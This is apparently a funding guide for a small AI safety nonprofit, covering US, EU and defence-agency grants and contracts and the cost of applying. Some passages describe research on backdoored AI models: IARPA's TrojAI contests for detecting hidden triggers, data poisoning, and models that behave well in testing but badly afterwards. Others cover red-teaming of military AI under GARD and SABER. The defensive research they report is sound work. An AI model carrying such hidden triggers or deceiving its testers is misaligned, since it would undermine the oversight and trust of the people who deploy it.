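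In September 2026 the newspaper Mint compared US CAISI's "just $10 million a year" with about £66 million for UK AISI. The American figure is slightly low, as NIST gives $11.0 million. The British figure is plausible, because UK AISI received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, which would be £60 million a year over four years or £80 million a year over three. At the exchange rate used for the invented nonprofit, £66 million is about $88 million, so the UK institute has roughly eight times as much to spend.

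The Trump administration wants to raise US CAISI's budget to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027 while cutting NIST's overall budget. NIST would use the increase for testing and collaborative research, including work on cyber-attacks, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese AI models. Gates and Szakal, who presented these plans, do not mention grants to outside researchers. Congress was still working on the 2027 budget at the time.

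Nonprofits may also find it harder to tell whom to approach. By October 2026 the institute had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

Outside organisations can work with NIST unpaid more easily than they can get funding from it. The NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, formerly the AI Safety Consortium, had grown to about 280 members when NIST reorganised it in 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST invited more organisations with relevant technical skills to join on a first-come, first-served basis. Members work in six groups, whose subjects include testing and evaluation, the risks and impacts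 of AI, and chemical and biological security.

Members join by signing a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory contribute staff time, equipment and facilities to joint work but not pay its partner. The invented nonprofit spends $200,000 a year per staff member once all its costs are included, so giving the consortium a tenth of one person's time would cost about $20,000 a year. The nonprofit might gain some influence over how NIST tests AI systems, but FedScoop noted that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. A donor asked to cover the $20,000 could reasonably want to know what earlier members had achieved.

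## What does the European Union offer?

The EU pays for AI research mainly through Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. A Horizon grant can cover all of a nonprofit's eligible costs, but the nonprofit normally has to join a group of organisations from at least three countries and work on a subject chosen by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission also buys AI safety work through contracts, and independent AI safety nonprofits have had more visible success with these contracts than with the grants.

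### How Horizon Europe works

For joint research projects, the Commission sets out the subjects it will fund, called topics, in a work programme that covers a year or two. Each topic has its own budget, deadline and description of the research the Commission wants. A nonprofit with a good idea on another subject has to wait for a topic that fits. (The European Research Council, a separate part of Horizon Europe, lets individual scientists propose their own subjects, but it chooses them largely on their scientific record.)

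Topic descriptions can be demanding. One topic in 2025 was about assessing general-purpose AI, models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The official text, *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* in the EU's CORDIS research database, allowed applicants to work on forecasting new capabilities, testing whether models help with weapons or cyber-attacks, or explaining how capabilities arise inside a model. AI safety nonprofits already work on all of these. But each project also had to involve social scientists, produce example benchmark tests, enter international evaluation contests and set aside time to coordinate with an EU partnership on AI, data and robotics.

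A ten-person nonprofit would struggle to do all that alone, and the rules normally require a consortium of at least three independent organisations in three different countries. At least one must be in an EU member state, and the other two in member states or "associated" countries, which have agreements to take part in the programme.

One member, the coordinator, submits the proposal and deals with the Commission afterwards. It collects forms from the partners, reports on the whole project and passes on their money. If a partner leaves, the coordinator must also submit a report on that partner's work and payments. The invented nonprofit could legally coordinate a project, but it would probably do better to join one led by a university or large research institute that has staff to handle this administration.

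Horizon Europe pays up to 100% of eligible costs in "research and innovation actions", which develop new knowledge or methods. In "innovation actions", which are closer to practical use, it still pays nonprofits up to 100% but companies only up to 70%. Eligible costs include a flat 25% for overhead, which may be more or less than a nonprofit's real overhead.

### Organisations outside the EU

The UK has been an associated country since 2024 and Switzerland since 2025. Their organisations can join consortia, coordinate them and receive EU money on much the same terms as organisations in France or Germany. Canada's narrower agreement still covers the part of Horizon Europe that funds joint projects on digital technology and security, including the AI topics described here.

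The US is not an associated country. An American nonprofit can often join a project, but it normally has to bring its own money unless the topic makes an exception or the Commission decides that its participation is essential. The EU calls an unpaid participant an "associated partner", which is confusing because such partners often come from countries that are not associated.

Some topics exclude American organisations. According to Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, a guide from a network of national advisers on Horizon Europe, the 2025 topic was open only to organisations in the EU, Iceland, Norway, Canada, Israel, South Korea, New Zealand, Switzerland and the UK. An American nonprofit that opened a European office would still have needed a security guarantee, because the office would have been controlled from an excluded country.

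The restrictions vary by topic. GOV.SI, the Slovenian government's website, lists the conditions for the 2026 digital topics, and at least one topic is open to organisations from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies that includes the US. An American nonprofit should read each topic's conditions before looking for partners, and check separately whether it would receive funding.

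### Calls on safe and trustworthy AI

The 2025 topic on general-purpose AI had a budget of €7 million for two grants of €3 million to €4 million each. The Commission received 28 proposals and chose two. It hoped the results would help its AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, evaluate those models.

A larger topic, SecureAI, closed on 15 September 2026. It covered protecting AI systems against attacks, such as planting hidden triggers in a model or tampering with its training data. RVO's *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems*, a summary by the Dutch government's enterprise agency, gives a budget of €21.2 million for four or five projects lasting about three years, which works out at €4.2 million to €5.3 million per project. An entry with the same title in reflecta's German funding directory lists the projects as innovation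 actions, so nonprofits should be able to get the 100% rate.

Headline figures can overstate the opportunity for AI safety nonprofits. In January 2026 the Commission opened two calls worth €307.3 million, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026). The larger call, worth €221.8 million, was for "trustworthy" AI services, but it also covered robotics, quantum technologies, photonics and virtual worlds. More than €40 million was for open internet software.

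One of the 2026 AI topics was a pilot for a European network of AI science. According to CORDIS's *Apply AI*, the Commission wanted leading European AI institutes with their own facilities and a significant number of research teams. The hypothetical nonprofit has perhaps one or two teams, so it would not qualify as one.

The word "trustworthy" also covers a lot of work that AI safety nonprofits rarely do. In *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), HaDEA, the EU agency that manages much of this funding, describes six projects run through the agency. One is building AI inspired by the brain and will test it in robots, finance and telecoms networks. Another models physical systems such as weather and turbulence. TRUMAN is probably the closest to AI safety. It develops defences against attacks on AI systems, but it also covers privacy and fairness and will test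 its methods in areas such as marketing and healthcare.

### What a place in a consortium is worth

KnoWare appears to be one of the two winners of the 2025 topic. It aims to detect dangerous or useful capabilities in AI models before they fully develop. The researchers will look for early signs, such as a model completing parts of a task that it cannot yet do from start to finish. They plan to use methods from psychological testing to detect gradual improvement where ordinary benchmarks seem to show a sudden jump.

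SINTEF's *KnoWare* lists 13 partners from nine countries. SINTEF, a large nonprofit research institute in Norway, coordinates the project. The partners include several companies and universities such as the University of Warwick in the UK and the University of Guelph in Canada. None appears to be an independent AI safety nonprofit like Redwood Research or FAR.AI.

The grant recipient closest to an AI safety nonprofit is CAIRNE, a nonprofit association that connects European AI laboratories and lobbies for European AI research. It is partly an AI policy organisation, but its main concern is the strength of European research rather than the dangers of advanced AI. Its share of the KnoWare grant is not clear from public descriptions of the project.

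If the two winning projects split the €7 million equally and KnoWare's 13 partners split their half equally, each partner would get about €269,000, or €90,000 a year for three years. At an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro, that is about $103,000 a year, which would pay for about half of one person at the invented nonprofit's full cost of $200,000 per staff member. Real shares are probably uneven, and a partner doing much of the research would get more.

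This makes Horizon Europe a poor source of money for the nonprofit's $800,000 project. It could suit a nonprofit that already wants to work with European universities and has a well-defined piece of research to contribute. For example, a group that specialises in testing models for biological risks could have done that testing as part of a project under the 2025 topic.

### Lump-sum grants

In an ordinary Horizon grant, partners report what they actually spent and the Commission reimburses the costs it accepts. In a lump-sum grant, it agrees a price for each part of the project beforehand and pays when the work is done. The European Commission's *How to manage your lump sum grants* (2026) explains the process, which usually goes like this:

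1. The partners divide the project into work packages, which are blocks of related work, and estimate what each partner will spend on each package. The estimates must be realistic and follow the same rules on eligible costs as an ordinary grant.
2. Expert reviewers judge the estimates along with the research. They mark a proposal down if its costs are clearly too high or too low, and they can recommend cutting the grant but not increasing it.
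3. The grant agreement fixes the total and each partner's share of each work package. The Commission won't reopen the total later, even if prices change.
4. At the end of each reporting period, the coordinator declares each work package "completed" or "not completed", and the Commission's project officer decides whether to agree.
5. The Commission pays for the completed packages. If one is unfinished, it pays nothing for that package yet, but the partners can finish it and declare it again in a later period.
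6. At the end of the project, the Commission may pay part of the price for a package that the partners could not finish for good reasons.

The consortium also gets an advance at the start, so partners do not have to pay for everything themselves until the first package is complete.

In Horizon Europe, "completed" means that the partners did the work, whether or not it succeeded. For example, if a nonprofit agrees to test a new method for detecting deception in AI models and runs the tests properly, the Commission should pay even if the method doesn't work. This matters for safety research, where a negative result may be just as useful to other researchers as a positive one.

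The larger risk is that a partner doesn't finish its work. Suppose the example nonprofit and two universities split a €300,000 work package into equal shares of €100,000. The nonprofit and one university finish their shares, but the other university loses its only specialist and finishes half of its share. Together, the partners have completed five-sixths of the package.

At the next interim payment, the Commission pays nothing for the package, even though the nonprofit has finished. What happens by the end of the project depends on why the work is incomplete and what the partners did about it:

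| Situation at the end of the project | Payment for the package |
|---|---|
| The university finishes late, or a partner does equivalent work | €300,000 |
| Nobody can replace the specialist, and the Commission accepts five-sixths of the work | €250,000 |
| The university deliberately stopped cooperating | €200,000 |
| The partners never reported the delay or tried to fix it | €0 |

These outcomes follow examples in the Commission's guide. In the worst case, the nonprofit could lose its whole €100,000 (about $115,000, or 23% of its reserves) despite having done its own work. Overspending can have the same effect. According to the guide, the Commission would reject a package if the partners stopped work because it cost more than expected and they did not try to solve the problem.

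According to the guide, partners can also protect themselves by reporting a delay early, asking to amend the grant, or replacing the missing work with something equivalent. They can split long work packages to match the reporting periods, so that less money depends on each decision, but the Commission discourages dividing a project into many small packages. The nonprofit should also make sure that the consortium agreement (the contract between the partners) states who bears the loss if one of them fails to deliver.

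In return, the accounting is much lighter. The grant doesn't require the partners to keep financial records for the project or report their actual costs, and the Commission doesn't audit those costs. The partners must still keep evidence of the work, such as lab notebooks, technical documents and publications. The Commission can ask experts to review that evidence after it has paid, sometimes years after the project ends.

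The partners can also spend the money as they see fit if they do the agreed work. A nonprofit can keep the difference if the work costs less than it estimated, but has to find the extra money elsewhere if it costs more. A lump sum is probably better than an ordinary grant for a small organisation that has no finance department, trusts its partners and can estimate its costs well. Computing costs may be the hardest to estimate, since researchers often don't know at the start how many experiments they will need.

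### Contracts from the EU AI Office

The AI Office also pays outside organisations directly, but as a customer. Its job under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, includes checking whether companies with general-purpose models follow the rules and investigating the most serious risks. The Office lacks some of the expertise this requires, so in 2025 the Commission invited bids to provide it.

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divided the work into six contracts, called lots. Five dealt with risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation and wider effects on society. The sixth was for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) put the contracts' total value at €9 million.

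An online post by the head of a procurement firm, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, encouraged safety organisations to bid. The title is rather optimistic, since €9.08 million was the total for all six lots. The post lists €1.8 million for the weapons lot, €2 million for cyber-attacks and €1.8 million for loss of control.

A consortium led by FAR.AI won the weapons lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names two other members: SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. Over three years, the group will describe how AI could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It will set risk thresholds, develop tests, try them on leading models, and regularly brief the Commission on new models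 and incidents.

The announcement doesn't include the amount FAR.AI's group will receive, so the advertised €1.8 million is the best guide. If all six organisations shared it equally, each would get €100,000 a year, close to the average KnoWare share. By comparison, FAR.AI raised more than $30 million from private funders. The contract may matter more to FAR.AI as a chance to shape how the EU tests AI models than as income.

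The tender gave FAR.AI and SecureBio a route to EU money, although both are based in the US and could not have joined the 2025 grant topic from there. SecureBio (2026) calls the EU work its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from US CAISI. So US CAISI does pay some nonprofits despite its small budget, by buying evaluations from them.

The AI Office chose a research consultancy as well as nonprofits. It picked Technopolis Group, which had helped it prepare a code of practice for AI companies, for the lot on risks to society. It is less clear who leads the other four lots. FAR.AI is a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will try to get models to behave harmfully.

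The biggest difference between these contracts and a Horizon grant is who can use the results. The 2025 grant topic required researchers to make their benchmarks available to AI companies and policymakers, and normally to publish their results openly. Contractors under the tender develop evaluation tools that are private to the European Commission. Secrecy makes sense for tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and it also makes it harder for companies to train their models to pass the tests. A nonprofit that wants to publish its methods should check what the contract allows before it bids.

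A contract can still suit a small nonprofit with a rare skill. The nonprofit does not have to lead a bid, since the main contractor can hire it for one task. FAR.AI's group hired Equistamp this way to build evaluations. The nonprofit's price should cover its full costs, including overhead, because it cannot assume the Commission will pay more if the work takes longer than expected.

### After 2027

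Horizon Europe ends in 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor for 2028 to 2034 with a budget of €175 billion, almost twice the current programme's. It would keep the name Horizon Europe and be closely linked to a new European Competitiveness Fund, which is meant to strengthen European industry. The final budget and rules depend on negotiations between the European Parliament and the member states.

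The Commission wants broader topics and more lump-sum grants. Broader topics would help a small nonprofit, because it could propose its own approach instead of waiting for a topic that matches its work. More lump sums would mean less accounting, but also more projects in which one partner's failure can delay or reduce everyone's payment. The link to the competitiveness fund could put safety research at a disadvantage if reviewers favour projects that promise new products for European companies.

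The UK, Switzerland and Canada will need new arrangements to take part as associated countries after 2027. A British nonprofit that wins a grant under the current programme can normally finish its project, but it may not be able to apply for another on the same terms.

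## What do defence and intelligence agencies offer?

US defence and intelligence agencies fund research on making AI systems resist attack, behave predictably and contain no hidden faults. AI safety nonprofits work on similar problems, but the agencies mostly buy this research through contracts, which they have awarded to companies, universities and large research institutes. A ten-person nonprofit has a better chance as a subcontractor than as the lead contractor.

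Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, cite an estimate that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, or 95% of the federal total. Most of that spending was unrelated to safety.

DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), fund most of the relevant research. Both run programmes lasting a few years, each with a specific technical goal. They pay several competing teams, called performers, to pursue the goal, and usually pay someone else to test the results.

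### Why they fund work close to AI safety

Military systems face opponents who want them to fail. When DARPA (2019) launched a programme on attempts to deceive AI, it gave the example of a self-driving car that read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. An enemy might use a similar trick to hide a tank from a drone.

Agencies also use AI models that other organisations have trained. A saboteur could tamper with the training data so that a model works normally until its input contains a particular word or image. AI safety researchers worry about a similar pattern, in which a model behaves well during testing and badly afterwards, but they think it could also arise without a saboteur.

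AI companies won't necessarily solve the government's national security problems. When NSF announced AI Forge with DARPA, it argued that many of the most important ones get little attention because solving them has no immediate commercial use.

### Four programmes

| Programme | Aim | How the agency tests the work | Some of the performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD (DARPA, finished) | Defences against many kinds of deception | Attack scenarios on a shared testbed | Intel, IBM, MITRE, University of Chicago |
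| TrojAI (IARPA, finished) | Finding and removing hidden triggers | Models that the performers have never seen | SRI International, ICSI, Arm, Peraton |
| AIQ (DARPA, awards from 2025) | Mathematical guarantees of what a model can do | A separate team checks the predictions | SRI International, Kitware |
| SABER (DARPA, awards in 2026) | Attacking battlefield AI to find its weaknesses | Exercises with ground and air vehicles | BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin |

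GARD produced free tools that any researcher can use. They include Armory, a platform for testing defences repeatedly under the same conditions, according to DARPA's *GARD* page. DARPA also passed technology from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office, as DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported.

TrojAI was probably the closest of the four to mainstream AI safety research. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, explain how IARPA and its testers, including NIST, ran it as a series of contests:

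1. The testers prepared a batch of AI models and hid triggers in some of them.
2. The performers used a practice set to build software that could tell the two kinds apart.
3. The testers ran that software on models they had kept secret.
4. A public leaderboard listed the scores, and researchers outside the programme could enter too.

The research teams settled on two main methods. Looking for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers was quick but worked less well as models grew. Working backwards to reconstruct the trigger was more successful but needed far more computing power.

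The testers also tried simple detectors that read a language model's internal activity to see whether a hidden behaviour was active. Across 40 models, the detectors scored an average of 0.935 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.998 when the testers had trained models to give the unwanted response straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later.

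These results are useful to anyone worried about deceptive AI, but nobody found a way to be sure of removing a trigger completely. The programme also mostly left out models with more than about seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the results may not apply to today's much larger systems.

AIQ deals with the problem that ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how an AI model will behave in use, because a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. DARPA's *AIQ* page describes a search for mathematics that can predict when a capability will or won't appear. Some teams develop the theories, and the software company Kitware tests their predictions on full-scale models under a $3.7 million contract, according to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

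SABER is much more directly military. DARPA wants a "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, for autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Researchers have mostly tested such attacks in controlled conditions, so nobody knows how well they would work on a battlefield, according to DARPA's *SABER* page. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

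Both contracts are worth nearly twice what the invented nonprofit spends in a year, but winning one takes time. DARPA (2024) gave applicants to AIQ three weeks to submit an abstract and ten weeks to submit a full proposal. SRI's award came nine months after the proposal deadline, based on the notice in SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). A nonprofit with three months of reserves could not pay idle researchers for that long.

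### Which nonprofits took part

Several performers are nonprofits, but of a different kind from Redwood Research. SRI International is a large research institute that gets most of its funding from contracts, and MITRE runs research centres for the US government. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley is smaller but has long worked with UC Berkeley. SRI and ICSI each led a TrojAI team.

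No AI safety nonprofit funded mainly by donations is among the performers named by DARPA, IARPA or the contractors. Announcements often leave out subcontractors, though, so such a nonprofit may have had a small, unpublicised role.

### What was open in 2026

AI Forge is still the most relevant programme, even though only US universities and military academies can lead a project. According to GovSignals, a university may bring in subcontractors, consultants and industry partners with Riverside Research's approval. The rules bar national laboratories and some other government-linked research centres from taking part but do not mention independent nonprofits, so a nonprofit can probably join a team.

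The budget cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million, including overhead but not computing. The invented nonprofit's $800,000 project would use more than half of that, so it would probably have to propose something smaller. Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle, so the university's administrators would have to back the nonprofit's project over all the others on campus. GovSignals expects a new call about every six months.

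DARPA also funded AICRAFT, a pilot for individual researchers run by the software company AE Studio. Six researchers would each get two weeks of help from AE Studio's engineers to test an idea about alignment, control or interpretability. They would receive $1,000 for about four hours of their time, and the best project might continue for three months. The pilot is an inexpensive way to test risky ideas, but it doesn't cover salaries.

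The UK's closest equivalent to these programmes is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 with £8.2 million of initial funding. Its partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, UK AISI and several universities. The ministry also buys research from outside organisations through innovation competitions, normally under contract. A British nonprofit could bid for suitable work, but the competitions are mostly for military technology rather than AI safety research.

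### Contracts and "other transactions"

DARPA usually starts with a broad agency announcement, which describes a problem, invites different ways to solve it, and lists the types of agreement DARPA may use. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)* announcement included grants in that list, but the AIQ announcement did not.

"Other transactions", like those in NSF's X-Labs programme, fall outside the standard rules for both federal contracts and grants. Congress created this option partly to attract organisations that don't normally work for the government. DARPA and the recipient negotiate many of the terms.

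| Agreement | Accounting | Intellectual property |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Simple if the price is fixed; otherwise the nonprofit must track each project's costs well enough to pass a government audit | The nonprofit normally keeps its inventions, but the government gets a free licence and broad rights to data and software it paid for |
| Cooperative agreement | The usual federal grant rules | The nonprofit normally keeps its inventions, and the government gets a free licence |
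| Other transaction | Negotiable, and often close to the nonprofit's normal accounts | Negotiable |

With a fixed price, as with an EU lump sum, the nonprofit covers any overspending. If the invented organisation agreed to do its project for $800,000 and the work cost $900,000, it would lose $100,000, a fifth of its reserves.

Negotiating an other transaction takes legal help, which a large contractor already has on staff but a small nonprofit may not. The nonprofit may also have to pay part of the cost. In the announcement for DICE, a programme on decentralised AI, DARPA warned that it might require "resource sharing" under both kinds of other transaction it offered. For research agreements, US law says the government should pay no more than the other parties do, where practicable. On an $800,000 project, the hypothetical nonprofit could have to provide $400,000.

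The law on prototype agreements is more favourable to nonprofits. A large defence company may have to pay a third of a prototype's cost unless a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the work. Even a small nonprofit could therefore be a valuable partner for a large contractor.

### Conditions that come with the money

The most important condition for a research nonprofit is publication review, which requires it to send papers, talks and software to the agency and wait for permission to release them. DARPA generally doesn't require this for "fundamental research", whose results scientists would normally publish. The nonprofit should get that status in writing before it signs, and a subcontractor should check that the status covers its part of the project.

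AI Forge accepts only fundamental research and expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences. AIQ's call also encouraged open-source licences, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. An open licence suits a nonprofit that gives its work away, but not one that plans to sell a testing tool.

Some projects involve controlled information, which the recipient must protect even though it is not secret. Even AI Forge requires basic computer security, such as limits on who can log in. A university that is still setting this up may apply but must meet the final requirements to receive an award.

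SABER is more restrictive. GrantExec's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a listing in a commercial funding directory, describes it as open to US organisations that can handle classified information. To get the required clearance, a nonprofit needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it. Its staff also need their own clearances, which would rule out most foreign researchers.

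Foreign staff can also complicate unclassified projects. On AI Forge, only US citizens and permanent residents can be lead researchers. Every other foreign participant needs approval before the team presents its proposal, and permanent residents must go through the approval process too.

Defence agencies can often stop funding a project partway through. Suppose DARPA awarded a nonprofit $800,000 in two equal phases and could decline to start the second. The nonprofit could count on only $400,000, so it would be unwise to hire someone for both phases without another source of money.

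### Should safety researchers take military money?

Supporters argue that the armed forces need reliable AI and can pay for it. The LessWrong post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. AE Studio made a similar case for AICRAFT. A military cannot safely use an AI system that pursues hidden goals, so its requirements could create a large, well-funded demand for alignment research.

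The science journalist Mordechai Rorvig objected to AICRAFT on the same forum. He considers militaries among the worst possible users of AI, because they may want systems that are dangerous by design. In his view, an AI system that reliably obeys an army is safe only if it also has firm moral principles, such as respect for peace and the law.

Supporters replied that the military will build AI anyway, and that a boycott would only make its systems less reliable. This is a good argument for doing the research but a weaker one for taking defence money to do it. If Coefficient Giving would fund the same study, the nonprofit could publish the results and the military could still use them.

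The same point also weakens the case for refusing DARPA's money, because a nonprofit that refuses it cannot stop DARPA from reading its papers. Refusal mainly affects which questions the nonprofit studies and whom it works with.

Another argument for accepting this money is that much of the work is basic research, like the projects NSF funds. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, AI researchers in Montreal, reject this argument. They cite an analysis of Defense Department calls for proposals from 2007 to 2023, which found that some "basic research" calls favoured applicants who would build long-term ties with the department or train students for defence jobs. They recommend civilian science funding and trustworthy foundations instead. They also suggest that researchers who cannot avoid military money look for ways to sabotage the military's agenda, which would be hard for a nonprofit to do without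 breaching its contract.

The critics also fear an arms race, and better safety research could make it worse if it persuades militaries to use AI sooner. There is some evidence for this concern in AI Forge, whose sponsors hope the research will speed up federal agencies' adoption of AI. Supporters can answer that armies under pressure may deploy unreliable systems anyway, and that an accident between two nuclear powers could be catastrophic. How the two risks compare depends on whether poor reliability is what holds militaries back, which none of these programmes was designed to test.

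A nonprofit that takes military money may also lose some of its staff. After OpenAI agreed to put its models on a classified US military network, Nick (2026), in *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*, urged the careers charity 80,000 Hours to stop advertising OpenAI's jobs. This is weak evidence about a nonprofit that studies defences against hidden triggers, since OpenAI was supplying a product for military use. But if one researcher left, the invented organisation would lose a tenth of its staff, so it should ask them before it applies.

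A nonprofit can decide on each defence programme separately. It could reasonably join an AIQ team that publishes its methods and still refuse to help test battlefield vehicles for SABER.

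## How much does it cost to apply, and how often do applicants win?

About one in 13 applications to the Alignment Project won a grant. If an expression of interest takes 40 hours and a full proposal another 120, applicants together spent roughly $61,000 in salaries for each award UK AISI made, or about 10% of the average award. A nonprofit has to pay for the time spent on a losing application from other funds.

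### Success rates

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI invited 101 applicants to write full proposals, then chose 60 winners. About 7.5% of all applications succeeded, compared with 59% of those that reached the full-proposal stage.

The Systemic AI Safety Grants were about as competitive. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to a shortlist of 82. An expert panel then assessed the shortlist, and UK AISI chose the 20 winners.

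| Competition | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | About 7.5% |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Over 300 | 20 | Under 7% |
| Horizon Europe's 2025 topic on general-purpose AI | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| NSF, all subjects, per year | Over 43,000 | About 8,300 | About 19% |

The last two rates are rough guides. The Horizon topic offered only two grants, so its rate is weak evidence about the rest of the programme. NSF's figure is an average across all sciences, and grants from its AI programmes may be harder or easier to win.

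UKRI's ordinary grants are easier to win than UK AISI's, at least for organisations that can apply. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives success rates of 26% for standard grants from UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council and 23% for research grants from its medical council. Some universities screen proposals before submitting them, and these rates don't count the ones they reject.

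An individual nonprofit's odds may be far from the average. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) looked at 50 American researchers who had applied for federal grants in 2009–2011 and again in 2012. Of the 35 who had won a grant in the earlier period, 17 won again, compared with only one of the 15 who had won nothing. The sample is tiny, and the earlier winners may simply have been stronger researchers. But new organisations also have reason to expect below-average odds from UK AISI, which told applicants that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field.

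AI writing tools could push success rates down further by making applications easier to write. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher because it was worried about AI-generated proposals. One researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. But the agency also said that few researchers were exceeding the new limit, so this is evidence of some extreme cases rather than a widespread increase. The Alignment Project's 800 applications aren't clear evidence of such an increase either, because a new worldwide programme with awards of up to £1 million would have attracted many applicants anyway.

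### How long a proposal takes

The best evidence comes from three surveys of academics. Von Hippel and von Hippel surveyed American astronomers and psychologists, and Herbert, Barnett and colleagues surveyed Australian health researchers for *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (2013). The newest survey, by Pollitt and colleagues, covered applicants to the two UKRI councils.

| Survey | Respondents | Time per proposal |
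|---|---|---|
| von Hippel and von Hippel | 195, in 2012 | Average of 116 hours for the lead applicant and 55 for the rest of the team |
| Herbert and colleagues | 285, who had applied in 2012 | Average of 38 working days for a new proposal and 28 for a resubmission |
| Pollitt and colleagues | 448, in 2022–2023 | Median of 25 seven-hour days for a lead applicant and 6 for a co-applicant |

All three surveys relied on people's memories, and none had a random sample. Only 9% of the applicants whom Pollitt and colleagues contacted replied, and people who resented the process may have been more eager to reply. In *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It*, a scientist who tracked his time counted 80 to 100 hours per proposal, somewhat less than the surveys suggest. He also found that recycling an old proposal saved almost no time, whereas the Australians reported saving about a quarter of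 the time.

Spending more time on a proposal did not clearly improve the odds of winning. Von Hippel and von Hippel found no link between time spent and success. Pollitt and colleagues found that winners had spent slightly less time than losers, after adjusting for differences between applicants. Strong researchers may need less time to write a good proposal, which could hide a real benefit from extra work. Still, a nonprofit has little reason to spend 300 hours on a proposal when 150 would produce a sound one.

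It's hard to know how well these numbers apply to a ten-person nonprofit. Its first government proposal could easily take longer than a professor's, because universities have research offices that help with budgets and forms, and experienced applicants work faster. But some academics blamed their own university's bureaucracy for much of the burden, and a small nonprofit can approve a budget in an afternoon. AI tools may also have cut drafting time since the surveys.

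Joining someone else's proposal takes much less time than leading one. The UK co-applicants spent about a quarter as long as the lead applicants. This is another advantage of university partnerships, which suit small nonprofits in several of these schemes. Leading a European bid probably takes the most time. Pollitt and colleagues cite a survey of applicants to Horizon 2020, Horizon Europe's predecessor, who spent 27 days on a single-stage application and 43 on one with several stages and an interview.

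### What an award costs in staff time

UK AISI did not publish how long applicants spent on their proposals, so the calculation uses assumed figures of 40 hours for an expression of interest and 120 more for a full proposal.

The assumed 40 hours for the first stage is roughly in line with an Australian health research scheme that asked for short proposals. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports that the scheme's applicants took about seven days on average, with a median of four or five. The two stages together come to 160 hours, slightly less than the 171 hours that the American teams reported. The full proposal would be intense work for a small organisation, because UK AISI gave shortlisted applicants four weeks and 120 hours would take up most of one researcher's time that month.

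On these assumptions:

1. 800 expressions of interest at 40 hours each take 32,000 hours.
2. 101 full proposals at 120 hours each take another 12,120 hours.
3. The total is 44,120 hours, or about 735 hours for each of the 60 awards.

If eight of the hypothetical nonprofit's ten staff are researchers who share its $1.1 million in research salaries and each work 1,650 hours a year, an hour of one researcher's time costs about $83. The table uses this rate to compare the cost of applying with the Alignment Project's average award of roughly $600,000.

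| Assumption | Hours per award | Salary per award | Share of average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, then 120 if shortlisted | 735 | $61,000 | 10% |
| Twice as long at both stages | 1,471 | $123,000 | 20% |
| One stage, with 160 hours from all 800 applicants | 2,133 | $178,000 | 30% |

The two-stage process therefore saves applicants about two-thirds of the effort that a single full application would have required. The first row is also close to findings elsewhere. Pollitt and colleagues put the cost of applying and reviewing at 13% of the money awarded, with applicants bearing 89% of that cost. Herbert and colleagues found that applicants' time alone came to 14% of the money awarded in the Australian scheme they studied.

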